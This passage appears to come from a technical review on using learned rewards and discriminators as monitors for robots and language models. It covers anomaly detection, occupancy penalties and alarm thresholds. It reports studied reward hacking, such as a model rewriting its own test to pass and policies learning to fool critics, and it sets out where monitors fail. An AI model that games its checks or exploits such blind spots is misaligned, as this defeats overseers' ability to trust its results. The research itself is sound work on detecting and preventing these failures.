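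The test favours the critic in two ways. First, it used the same kinds of error as the training, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of mistake. Fanconi and colleagues give examples for errors that models made on their own, but no success rate. Second, every test solution contained an error. The method places the error at the largest drop in the score, so it would mark one in a correct solution too, and a monitor would need a separate way to decide whether to raise an alarm.

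### When the learned reward rises and accuracy doesn't

In some runs, the policy's learned reward rose but its accuracy on unseen questions showed no lasting improvement. Fanconi and colleagues call this reward–task decoupling and found it more often when the critic trained on denser labels. They suggest that scoring every token multiplies the critic's mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, the Qwen2.5-7B policy trained this way reached 43.8%, below the 48.1% it reached with fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone.

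Neither the reward curve nor the critic's accuracy at telling sound solutions from unsound ones shows whether the policy has improved or has learned to fool the critic. The accuracy falls towards 50% in both cases. AUROC can miss the difference too. The critic for the policy that got only 38.4% of the school maths problems right had an AUROC of 71.4%, slightly higher than the 69.9% of the critic for the policy that got 85.8% right.

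Fanconi and colleagues also needed outcome labels to choose checkpoints, because they kept the weights with the best accuracy on a validation set. For comparison, they trained policies with actual correctness as the reward. These policies beat the best version of R-AIRL for all three models on all three question sets, so even a critic whose labels took success into account was an imperfect substitute for checking the answer.

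### A discriminator alongside a correctness test

Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, uses an automatic test to check whether an output is correct and a discriminator to assess whether it looks human. Comparing VARL with each part alone shows what the discriminator contributes.

Damani and colleagues ran a bug-fixing experiment with 22,000 faulty programs. With the discriminator as the only reward, the model learned to make edits of human size but not to make them correct, even though the discriminator received everything a programmer would need to judge correctness: the problem statement, the faulty program and the repair. They attribute this to the size of an edit being visible in every demonstration, while its correctness is only implicit. With the test as the only reward, the model got many more repairs right but rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to.

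In the full version of VARL, the discriminator has even less opportunity to learn correctness. Damani and colleagues train it only on model repairs that pass the tests, so that it learns other differences. This makes sense for training, because a failed repair gets no reward regardless of the discriminator's score. But it also means that nothing in training determines the score the saved discriminator would give a failed repair. It would be a poor correctness monitor, even though the training run that produced it was very successful.

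In a story-writing experiment by Damani and colleagues, a discriminator given complete stories relied heavily on their length, an even less useful feature than editing style. The model's stories swung between long and short during training. The researchers then gave the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, written by another language model. Training became steadier and the stories won more comparisons.

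#### Catching a model that cheats

The best result for the discriminator comes from an arithmetic game in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. It is supposed to leave the test alone, but it can earn the reward by rewriting the test to accept anything. Damani and colleagues measured this reward hacking as the gap between the pass rate on the returned test and the pass rate on an untouched copy.

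Models trained first on demonstrations and then on the test reward cheated more than 96% of the time at all three strengths of a penalty for drifting from the demonstration-trained model. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1%, and accuracy on the untouched test rose from 20% to 60%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

Cheating rose briefly around step 30 before it fell. Damani and colleagues suspect that once it became common, the discriminator began to treat it as a sign of the model. The density-ratio formula fits this account. If a perfect discriminator could see only whether an answer cheated, its scores would depend on how common cheating was among the model's passing answers:

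| Share of passing answers that cheat | Score for cheating | Score for honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |

When the model cheats in fewer than 10% of its answers, cheating is more typical of the demonstrations than of the model, so the score encourages it. Above 10%, the score discourages it. On this simple account, cheating should have settled near 10% instead of 1%. The real discriminator may have discouraged cheating even below 10% because half of each training batch was a random sample of all earlier passing answers, including the ones that cheated.

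The first row is the worrying one for a monitor, because a discriminator saved at the end of a successful run, without that store of old answers, could rate a cheating answer well above an honest one. Damani and colleagues' figures show how often the trained model cheated, not how well the saved discriminator would detect cheating.

Cheating was also unusually easy to see because, unlike a wrong sum, it changed a file that most demonstrations left alone. In this experiment too, the discriminator alone hardly improved accuracy.

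### Learned critics that choose between outputs

These results suggest that source labels mainly teach style, but *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) is a good counterexample. It trains a critic on source labels alone, and that critic improves accuracy on maths problems. The method, RARO, shows the critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. The critic writes out its reasoning, then names the expert's answer or declares a tie. It gets full reward for naming the expert's answer and a little over half for a tie.

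At test time, the policy wrote 16 answers to each problem and the critic picked one by knockout tournament. On DeepMath, a collection of difficult maths problems, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 49.1% to 57.9% for one with 3 billion. The critic had trained on pairs of one expert answer and one policy answer, but here it compared two answers from the same policy, so recognising the source could not have helped.

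It probably worked partly because the critic is given only the policy's answers and not its reasoning, which leaves less style to recognise. The critic's own reasoning also mattered. Without it, the smaller model's accuracy before any tournament was 35.9% instead of 41.3%, and with a critic that judged one answer at a time, it was 36.9%.

Another likely reason is that the policy was often wrong. If the expert is always right and a critic can use only the correctness of each answer, it can tell expert from policy 79% of the time when the policy is right 41% of the time. When the policy is right 95% of the time, that accuracy falls to 53%, and almost any quirk of style would be more informative. Training on source labels can therefore produce a critic that tracks success while failures are common and easy to recognise, but a deployed robot ought to fail much less often.

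RARO's critic also can't score a single run. An engineer could have it compare each delivery with a demonstration on the same route, but a delivery with a harmless detour might then lose the comparison.

Sun and van der Schaar trained a critic to tell a fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, then tested it by using it to choose among the fine-tuned model's answers. GPT-4 judged the comparisons. Against the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers, the chosen answers won 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost 18%. On helpfulness they won 93% and lost 3%. Against answers chosen by a reward model trained on human preferences, the critic's choices did better on harmlessness (42% wins, 23% losses) and slightly worse on helpfulness (32% wins, 38% losses).

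GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, which weakens this evidence. If GPT-4 gives higher ratings to answers that resemble its own, a critic could win these comparisons by measuring resemblance. Sun and van der Schaar reduce this worry by also scoring the answers with separate, publicly available reward models, and those scores favoured the same critic.

PARED, the discriminator with eight named features, recognised demonstrations well but was much less useful for choosing among another model's answers. Wiliński and colleagues report that its choice beat a random one in 54.1% of decided comparisons when the audience was adults and 62.7% when it was children. The 95% interval for adults runs from 48.8% to 59.3%, so that result may be no better than chance.

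### A protocol for testing outcomes

The engineer first defines success and labels runs without looking at the scores. For the delivery robot, success could mean that the parcel reached the right office undamaged and the robot touched nobody on the way. A scanner at the office and a bump sensor could supply most of the labels, and a person could settle doubtful cases from video. The labels should come from a check that the policy can't influence, like the untouched copy of the test in the arithmetic game. If a judge labels the runs, the judge shouldn't also be the demonstrator.

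Both the successes and the failures should be runs by the policy that the monitor will watch. If demonstrations were used as the successes, a discriminator that recognised only whether a run was controlled by joystick would get an AUROC of 100%. Taking every run from the same policy prevents this, because the source of a run then can't distinguish successes from failures.

The next step is to calculate the AUROC within each task. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries on the ground floor, of which nine succeed, and ten across the courtyard, of which one succeeds. The discriminator gives every ground-floor delivery 0.8 and every courtyard delivery 0.2. Over all twenty deliveries, the AUROC is 90%. Within each route it is 50%, because the score can't tell a good delivery from a bad one. A list of failure rates by route would be just as informative. The within-task figure counts only pairs from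 the same task:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k}{\sum_k n_k^{+}\,n_k^{-}}$$

Here n_k⁺ and n_k⁻ are the numbers of successes and failures on route k, and W_k is the number of success–failure pairs on that route in which the success scores higher, with ties counting half. Routes without failures add no pairs, so the engineer may have to run the hard routes more often. With 200 successes and 20 failures, an AUROC of 75% is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, which is too imprecise for choosing between two similar discriminators.

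Failed deliveries often take longer because the robot gets stuck, so a summed score may measure little more than time. As a control, the engineer should calculate the AUROC of elapsed time alone. If that is 80% and the discriminator's is 82%, the discriminator separates failures from successes only slightly better than elapsed time does. A stricter test is to score only the first minute of every run, which removes differences in length and also shows whether the warning comes early.

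For text, the engineer also needs to control for format. They can compare only complete answers of similar length, put them all into one template and score them again. If the AUROC then fell from 85% to 60%, it would mean that much of the score's apparent ability to separate correct from incorrect answers came from layout or unfinished answers.

Calibration comes last. It needs a separate set of labelled runs, because a calibration curve tested on the same runs it was fitted to will look more accurate than it is. An engineer who only wants to rank runs for human review can skip this step.

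If the within-task AUROC stays close to 50%, recalibration won't help, and the engineer should change the labels and retrain. As in R-AIRL, the positives would be the demonstrations and the policy's successful runs. The negatives would be the policy's failed runs and failures staged by the demonstrator. The engineer then needs to test the new discriminator on runs that weren't used to train it. Unlike the original discriminator, which is a by-product of imitation learning, this one requires someone to label the outcomes.

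## Testing whether the score detects departures from normal behaviour

Sometimes the designer has no labelled outcomes and only wants to know whether behaviour has departed from normal. For example, the office may trust the way its delivery robot drives and want to know whether it still drives that way after a software update. A score that measures resemblance is close to what the designer needs in this case. The robot's behaviour before the update defines what is normal, and an alarm means only that the updated robot behaves differently.

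### Unusual and bad are different properties

Behaviour can be unusual without being bad, and bad without being unusual. Suppose 1,000 deliveries divide up like this:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Taking the normal route (930) | Driving over the flower bed, as the trusted robot also does (10) |
| Unusual | Taking a detour around building work (50) | Driving down the stairs (10) |

A perfect departure detector flags the 60 unusual deliveries and no others. If it is used as a safety alarm, only 10 of its 60 alarms are for bad deliveries, and it misses half of the 20 bad deliveries. Better training can't fix this, because the detector already identifies departures perfectly.

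The false alarms appear in a log, where someone can dismiss them, but a missed departure like the flower bed goes unreported. Improvements also count as departures, so a robot that learned to take corners more gently than the trusted one would set off the alarm.

### Anomaly detectors built on learned rewards

Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to use a learned reward as an anomaly detector. Their training method resembles AIRL's. It raises the reward on recorded behaviour and lowers it on the behaviour of a policy that is learning to maximise the same reward. The reward network has ten outputs, each trained on a different random resample of the data. The score for a step is

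$$n(s,a) = \frac{\bar r_\theta(s,a) - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where the first term is the average of the ten outputs, and the other two are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all the observations. A step that scores below −2 counts as an anomaly. A more cautious version also requires the ten outputs to roughly agree.

They tested it on two collections of location records. From GeoLife, which contains the daily movements of 182 people, they chose ten people and learned a separate reward for each. The anomalies were mostly other people's trips, plus a few odd detours that they labelled by hand. The other collection covers more than a million trips by 442 taxi drivers in Porto, for whom they learned one shared reward. The anomalies there were trips of more than 50 minutes, whose records they shortened so that length alone would not identify them.

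In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were right and recall is the share of anomalies caught. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. The local outlier factor flags points in sparse regions of the data, and the autoencoder flags sequences it reconstructs badly.

| Detector | GeoLife precision | GeoLife recall | GeoLife F1 | Taxi precision | Taxi recall | Taxi F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
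| Local outlier factor | 15% | 61% | 0.25 | 48% | 48% | 0.48 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 20% | 72% | 0.31 | 87% | 56% | 0.68 |
| Learned reward | 31% | 85% | 0.46 | 92% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Learned reward, cautious version | 35% | 84% | 0.50 | 94% | 53% | 0.68 |

The learned reward did clearly better on GeoLife and slightly better on the taxi data. It could also locate a departure within a trip. In one example, the score fell during a strange detour and recovered on the ordinary journey home.

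The detector's precision on GeoLife would be a problem in practice, though. It was 35% on test sets in which 10% of the trips were anomalous, and fell to 18% when 5% were. Both figures imply that the detector flagged between 17% and 20% of normal trips. If only 1% of trips were anomalous, about one alarm in twenty would be correct.

These anomalies, such as someone else's walk to work or a long taxi ride across Porto, were also unusual rather than bad. The results are therefore evidence that a learned reward can detect departures from normal behaviour, but they don't show whether it can detect harm.

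#### Learning from the anomalies instead

In *Sequential Adversarial Anomaly Detection for One-Class Event Data*, Zhu, Yuchi and colleagues (2019) had the opposite data problem, because a department store gave them records of credit card fraud but no normal purchases. They trained a generator to imitate the fraudster, who served as the "expert". Meanwhile, a detector learned to score real fraud above the imitations, so a high score raises the alarm.

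The detector's score is the log-likelihood of the purchases so far, under a model in which each purchase changes the chance of further ones. This total changes as purchases accumulate, so a fixed threshold would mean different things after three purchases and after twenty. Zhu and colleagues recalculate the threshold after every event i, as the average score of n generated sequences cut off at the same point:

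$$\eta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} \ell\big(z^{(l)}_{1:i}\big)$$

The same idea would help with summed discriminator scores, which drift with the length of a delivery. If the trusted robot's total falls by 0.1 per step on average, an alarm set at −5 will go off on a typical delivery after 50 steps. A threshold that falls at the same rate avoids this false alarm, but it should sit well below the trusted average because roughly half of normal runs are below average at any moment.

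The fraud test used 1,121 fraudulent sequences, averaging 21 purchases each. Zhu and colleagues compared F1 after each purchase for their detector and four others, including Oh and Iyengar's. Zhu and colleagues' detector had the highest F1 overall and separated the sequences within the first ten purchases. It also did best on two sets of 1,000 simulated anomalies.

All 5,000 normal sequences came from a simulation in which events occur independently. Real shoppers don't behave that way, so a detector could have passed the fraud test just by distinguishing real card use from simulated data. A detector trained on known fraud can also miss new kinds of fraud. Training the delivery robot's monitor on known failures would reduce false alarms on harmless detours, but the monitor could miss a new kind of failure.

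#### Anomalous driving decisions

Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect bad driving in a simulator. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert driving policy, ranked the resulting drives, and learned a reward that reproduced the ranking. A small language model, adapted to read sensor data, then used each drive's observations, actions and learned rewards to predict whether the drive would end in a crash or off the road. They cut the ends off the training drives so that the model had to rely on early signs.

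The test set had more than 14,000 drives. Rules based on the vehicle's motion and surroundings labelled a drive anomalous if the vehicle zigzagged, braked or turned suddenly, straddled lanes, changed lanes repeatedly, or tailgated.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastola's method, TRAP | 75% | 90% | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network trained on crash labels | 93% | 51% | 0.66 |
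| One-class support vector machine | 50% | 78% | 0.61 |
| Oh and Iyengar's detector, rebuilt | 32% | 58% | 0.41 |

TRAP's AUROC was 90%, compared with 77% for the recurrent network. But TRAP was trained on crash labels, so its training data included information about outcomes, as did the data for the relabelled critics that Fanconi and colleagues trained. An ordinary discriminator is trained without this information.

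The last row is surprising because the published figures imply that the rebuilt detector flagged 58% of the anomalous drives and 98% of the normal ones. Reversing its output would have given a fairly good detector. Bastola and colleagues say they searched for the threshold with the best F1. The figures also imply that about 44% of the test drives were anomalous, so a threshold that flagged every drive would have given an F1 of 0.61, and a search on those drives would have found at least that. Either they tuned the threshold on different drives or something went wrong when the detector was rebuilt.

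Departure detectors also struggle here for the more general reason that anomalies are hardly unusual when they occur in 44% of drives, and the expert's training drives contained them too. This is the flower bed problem on a large scale. When Bastola and colleagues removed the two most common kinds of anomaly from the training drives, the F1 of isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, rose from 0.69 to 0.89, slightly above TRAP's 0.87. A departure detector can therefore detect bad driving if someone first removes the bad driving from the examples of normal behaviour.

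### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The detectors above assess individual trips or drives, but a discriminator can also measure how far a whole policy has moved from a trusted one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this measurement to prevent reward hacking. In the paper's traffic simulation, for example, the designers reward a high average speed. A car trained on this reward stops permanently on the slip road and blocks everyone behind it, so that motorway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars.

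The method assumes that the reward is a reasonable guide under a trusted base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and becomes unreliable as the new policy moves away from it. It therefore subtracts a penalty for that distance from the reward. Each round of training collects new runs from both policies and updates a discriminator to tell the two sets apart. The discriminator's output is high for the new policy, so it estimates the negative of the logit used in earlier sections.

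#### What occupancy reveals

A simpler penalty would compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state, as developers commonly do when training chatbots. But small differences in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a controller that manages a diabetic patient's insulin under a reward that overweights cost. At any moment it is only a little more likely than the trusted controller to give slightly less insulin, yet over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

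Suppose the delivery robot passes a dead end and gets stuck if it enters. At each step, the trusted robot has a 0.01% chance of entering and the updated robot has a 0.5% chance, so their action probabilities differ by about half a percentage point. After 300 steps, 3% of the trusted robot's deliveries are stuck, compared with 78% of the updated robot's. Occupancy includes the time spent in each state, so a discriminator that sees the robot's position can detect the difference easily.

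Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this kind of distance limits the damage. Let r be the correlation between the designers' reward and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. With r = 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33. With a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. They also prove that penalties on action probabilities can't give such a guarantee. For essentially any penalty of that kind, some environment exists in which the penalised reward rises while the true reward falls.

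#### Why chi-squared

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of occupancies over the new policy's steps, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_{\text{base}}} - 1\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_{\text{base}}}\right]$$

If a behaviour makes up 1% of the new policy's steps and 0.001% of the base policy's, a ratio of 1,000, it adds only 0.07 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence but about 10 to chi-squared. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages rare but extreme departures much more strongly.

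The same sensitivity magnifies the discriminator's errors, because calculating the ratio means exponentiating its output. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the output sometimes became extremely large, so they capped the penalty on each step and dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the divergence. This is sensible for keeping training stable, but it shouldn't be done in a monitor. In the example above, dropping the highest 1% would remove every instance of the strange behaviour.

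#### Results

The table gives the median true reward over five runs with chi-squared penalties. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
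| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in all four environments and did better than the action penalty in each. It made the biggest difference in the glucose environment, where small changes in dose accumulate. In a fifth environment, a chatbot, the two penalties are the same because each prompt gets a single answer. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better there than the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty (16.94 against 16.81, from a base of 16.37).

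Each of these figures uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A designer with a faulty reward couldn't choose the weight this way, because they couldn't measure the true reward. The results also depended on the discriminator's inputs. When it received only states, the chi-squared penalty scored −2.18 in traffic, barely better than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also checked the discriminator directly in the glucose environment, where they could calculate the exact ratio, and its estimates matched well. But the penalty had kept the two policies close together, so their distributions overlapped. The ratio would be much harder to estimate across a density chasm, where the distributions barely overlap.

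### When improvement is also a departure

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object that staying close to a trusted policy can also rule out the best behaviour. In four small grid worlds they compared a safe policy that had stopped learning, a policy that hacked the reward, and an ideal policy trained on the true reward. They asked whether the ideal policy would rank above both others under any penalty weight.

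Let J be a policy's measured reward, D its distance from the safe policy, and λ the weight. With O for the ideal policy, H for the hacking one and F for the frozen safe one, two conditions must hold:

$$J_O - \lambda D_O > J_F, \qquad \lambda\,(D_H - D_O) > J_H - J_O$$

Suppose the safe policy gets a reward of 10, the ideal policy 14 and the hacking policy 20, and the ideal and hacking policies are at distances 2 and 3 from the safe one. The ideal policy scores higher than the safe policy only if the weight on the distance penalty is below 2, and higher than the hacking policy only if the weight is above 6, so no weight makes it the best of the three. If the hacking policy were at distance 8, any weight between 1 and 2 would work.

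Opryshko and colleagues repeated the calculation for ten training runs in each grid world. They tried soft policies, which choose each action in proportion to its rating, and greedy policies, which nearly always take the top-rated action. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one weight worked.

| Grid world | Soft, √χ² | Soft, KL | Greedy, √χ² | Greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a box | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
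| Absent supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Watering tomatoes | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tomato results seem to contradict those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalised policy did very well at the same kind of task. Much of the difference comes from the trusted policies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then made a tenth of its actions random, so it was close to the ideal behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs in a simplified world without the object that makes hacking possible, and the policy transferred imperfectly to the full world.

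The critique is also narrow because it ranks only three finished policies, none of which was trained with the penalty. Training with the penalty could still produce a policy somewhere between the safe and the ideal one, which is all that Laidlaw and colleagues promise.

The percentages understate how often distance is useful for a monitor, because an alarm based on distance alone only needs D_H to be larger than D_O. In the example where no weight works, an alarm set at 2.5 would still go off for the hacking policy and not for the ideal one. But nobody knows the ideal policy's distance in advance, so the designer can't tell whether an updated robot at distance 2.7 has improved or started reward hacking.

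### Many samples or a single action

Detecting that a policy has changed is much easier than judging one of its actions. The engineer collects runs from the trusted robot and the updated one, then trains a new discriminator to tell them apart. The original discriminator is unsuitable because it was trained to distinguish the demonstrator from older versions of the policy. If the new discriminator does better than chance on runs it hasn't seen, the two robots' data differ.

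The discriminator doesn't have to be very accurate to detect a difference in behaviour. In the courtyard example, where one side took detours in 8% of steps and the other in 2%, the best possible discriminator labels only 53% of steps correctly. On 10,000 independent steps, guessing would give 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point. 53% is six standard errors above that, so the difference is almost certainly real.

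A single detour is much weaker evidence, because it is four times as likely from a robot that has changed in this way as from one that hasn't. If the engineer thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of such a change, seeing a detour raises that to 3.9%. But evidence accumulates over steps. If the engineer looks only at whether each step is a detour, each of the changed robot's steps provides 0.053 nats of evidence on average, so 100 independent steps typically multiply the odds of a change by about 200.

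A single action is strong evidence only if the trusted robot almost never does it. For the behaviour with a ratio of 1,000, one instance would raise the same 1% suspicion to 91%. But the engineer has to know that ratio. If the behaviour never appears in 10,000 independent trusted steps, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 0.03%. The ratio could then be as low as 33, and one instance would raise the suspicion to only 25%.

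Population tests have the opposite weakness of missing rare departures. If the updated robot spends one step in 10,000 driving off the top of the stairs, and the trusted robot never does, a discriminator that identifies every such step gains only 0.005 percentage points of accuracy, too little for the test to pick up. A population test is suited to checking an update before release or looking for gradual drift from week to week, but it can't replace an alarm that responds to individual steps.

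#### Running the two tests

For the population test, the engineer should record both robots in the same weeks and on the same routes. Otherwise building work could change where a robot goes without any change in its policy. A useful control is to train a discriminator to distinguish two batches of trusted runs from different weeks. If it can, it is detecting something other than the update.

Neighbouring steps are not independent, so the standard error above is too small for real data. The engineer can instead retrain the discriminator 99 times, each time after shuffling the labels of whole deliveries. If there were no real difference, the real labels would have a 1% chance of giving higher accuracy on unseen deliveries than all 99 shuffles. A person must then look at the highest- and lowest-scoring steps to decide whether the change is an improvement.

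For single actions, the test set needs both usual and unusual examples of good and bad actions, and the engineer should report the alarm rate for each of the four combinations separately. A single AUROC for unusual against usual actions would reward the monitor for flagging unusual but good actions, such as detours. One for bad against good actions could be fairly high even if the monitor missed every action that was bad but usual, such as driving over the flower bed.

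## Setting the alarm and comparing it with purpose-built monitors

An engineer who uses a discriminator as a monitor has to decide how low its score must fall to trigger an alarm, how long it must stay there, and what the robot does next. Poor choices can make the alarm useless even if the score is a fairly good signal. In 2020, Ablett and colleagues made all three choices for a discriminator and measured how well it predicted failures.

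### A discriminator that stops the robot and asks

The FIRE system teaches a robot arm through demonstrations and corrections. A policy trained by behavioural cloning moves the arm while a discriminator scores each step. When the score stays low, the system stops the arm and prompts a person to judge whether it is about to fail. If so, the person steers the arm to a position from which the policy can finish the task, and the system adds those steps to the expert data. Stopping suits slow tasks in which nothing gets worse while the arm waits, but a delivery robot halfway through a closing lift door might be safer if it kept going.

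FIRE avoids two problems with reusing a discriminator from GAIL training. Its discriminator is never used to reward the policy, so the policy doesn't learn to exploit the discriminator's errors. The negative examples also come from a store of all the policy's past behaviour, which slows the drift between checkpoints.

FIRE's discriminator has a third advantage that makes the results harder to apply to GAIL. The simulator reports whether each episode succeeded, and FIRE adds the last step of every successful episode to the expert data, even if the policy chose the action. Ablett and colleagues did this so that successful states would always score high. The labels therefore contain information about outcomes, and a discriminator trained only to tell expert from policy might do worse.

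### Whether 0.5 is the right threshold

FIRE treats any score below 0.5 as a bad sign. The argument for this threshold is that when the policy and the discriminator are both optimal, the expert's actions score 0.5 and any other policy's actions score less. If the policy falls short of the expert, the expert's actions should score 0.5 or more.

The formula for a perfect discriminator doesn't support applying FIRE's rule to single steps. The delivery robot's correct detour scored 0.2 and driving over the flower bed scored 0.5, so the rule would count the detour as a bad sign but not the damage to the flower bed.

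A weaker claim does hold for averages. If the expert and the policy have equal weight in the loss, a perfect discriminator satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}[D^*] = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\rho_E^2}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi} \;\ge\; \frac12, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D^*] = 1-\mathbb{E}_{E}[D^*] \;\le\; \frac12$$

In the courtyard example, the average scores are 0.518 for the demonstrator and 0.482 for the robot. The robot's average covers all its steps, and most of a good robot's steps belong to successful deliveries, so scores slightly below 0.5 would be normal when nothing is wrong. FIRE's current policy can average more than 0.5 because the discriminator also compares the expert with older, clumsier policies. Ablett and colleagues themselves call the 0.5 cutoff intuitive but somewhat arbitrary.

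### Waiting for several low scores

FIRE stops the arm only after β low scores in a row, where β is the length of the alarm window. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, and β starts at 20, so the first alarms need two seconds of low scores.

The person's answers then adjust the window. A false alarm lengthens it by one step, a missed failure shortens it by three, and a correct alarm leaves it unchanged. The window therefore stays steady when there are three false alarms for every missed failure. As the policy improves and failures become rare, false alarms make up most of the feedback and the window grows, so the alarm gets slower. Someone also has to keep watching for missed failures, which is the work FIRE is supposed to reduce.

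Some kind of window is necessary because false alarms on single steps add up, even over runs much shorter than a 300-step delivery. At an independent 1% per step, the chance of at least one in 70 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{70} \approx 0.505$$

About half of all good runs would set off the alarm. Keeping that figure to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of only 0.07% per step. An alarm based on a window of several steps can tolerate a much noisier score. Suppose each step of a good run has an independent 10% chance of scoring low. An alarm on single steps would go off in 99.9% of 70-step runs, while one that required three low scores in a row would go off in about 6%.

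Real scores are not independent, so a window helps less than this. It filters out brief dips, but a harmless detour keeps the score low for as long as it lasts.

Requiring an unbroken streak also makes failures easy to miss, because a single score above 0.5 resets the count. If each step of a failing run independently had a 90% chance of scoring low, the chance that 30 given consecutive steps all scored low would be only 4%, while the chance that at least 24 of them did would be 97%. Counting low scores within a window therefore misses fewer failures than requiring a streak, though it will raise more false alarms.

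### What the trial found

The tests used three tasks with a simulated arm. In the first, the arm pushed a block close to another block. In the second, it picked up a cylinder and put it on a coaster. In the third, it could move and turn freely, and had to pick up a long block and place it on a plate. Episodes lasted at most 70 steps in the first two tasks and 80 in the third.

Ablett and colleagues saved the policy and the discriminator 20%, 50% and 70% of the way through training. They ran each saved policy for 200 episodes without interrupting it, then varied the window to measure how many failures the alarm caught at different false-alarm rates. For comparison, they trained ten policies on the expert data and used the disagreement among them as a second alarm.

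The discriminator predicted failures better than chance in most of the nine combinations of task and training stage. It did better than the ten-policy method in some combinations and worse in others. Sounding an alarm whenever either method predicted a failure gave at least reasonable results in all nine. The discriminator's predictions didn't clearly improve with more data, possibly because the policy was also improving and its remaining failures were subtler.

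From the average scores of successful and failed episodes late in training, Ablett and colleagues estimated that windows for the three tasks needed at least 30, 35 and 50 steps to be right more often than not. These windows take up 43%, 50% and 63% of the longest possible episode. If something goes wrong at step 40 of the third task, only 40 steps remain, too few to fill a 50-step window. FIRE can therefore recognise a run that has been going badly for some time, but it would rarely give an early warning.

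FIRE's policies succeeded more than 80% of the time after at most 50 minutes of running, and they beat policies cloned from the same amount of ordinary demonstration data. This is good evidence for learning from corrections but little evidence about the discriminator, because the comparison didn't include a group in which people chose when to step in without the discriminator's help.

### How many alarms would be real

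A robot in service should fail far less often than a half-trained policy, so a larger share of alarms will be false even if the monitor's error rates stay the same. If 1% of 10,000 episodes fail, a monitor that catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes will produce 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
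| Succeeded | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms are real, or 7.5%. If half the episodes failed instead, the same monitor would be right in 89% of its alarms. In general, with a failure rate q, a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{qt}{qt + (1-q)f}$$

At a 1% failure rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, an operator sees twelve false alarms for every real one and will probably start to ignore them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8%. An AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common failures are.

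### Conformal thresholds

Engineers often set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. It requires a set of successful runs not used in training.

Suppose the office records 19 good deliveries, and the engineer notes the highest alarm score during each one. Higher means worse, as it would after reversing the sign of the logit. The engineer sets the threshold at the highest of these 19 scores. If the next good delivery happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and setting off the alarm.

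With M successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the worst scores, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

Each run contributes only the score from its worst moment, so the limit applies to the whole run and doesn't need correcting for the number of steps. The method also uses only the order of the scores, so it would work with the R-AIRL critic, which had an AUROC of 85% but a calibration error of 31%.

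An engineer could set FIRE's window in the same way. They would record the longest streak of scores below 0.5 in each of 19 good runs, and the alarm would go off only when a new streak was longer than all of these. This would replace manual adjustment, but the discriminator and the policy would both have to stay fixed afterwards.

The guarantee has several limits:

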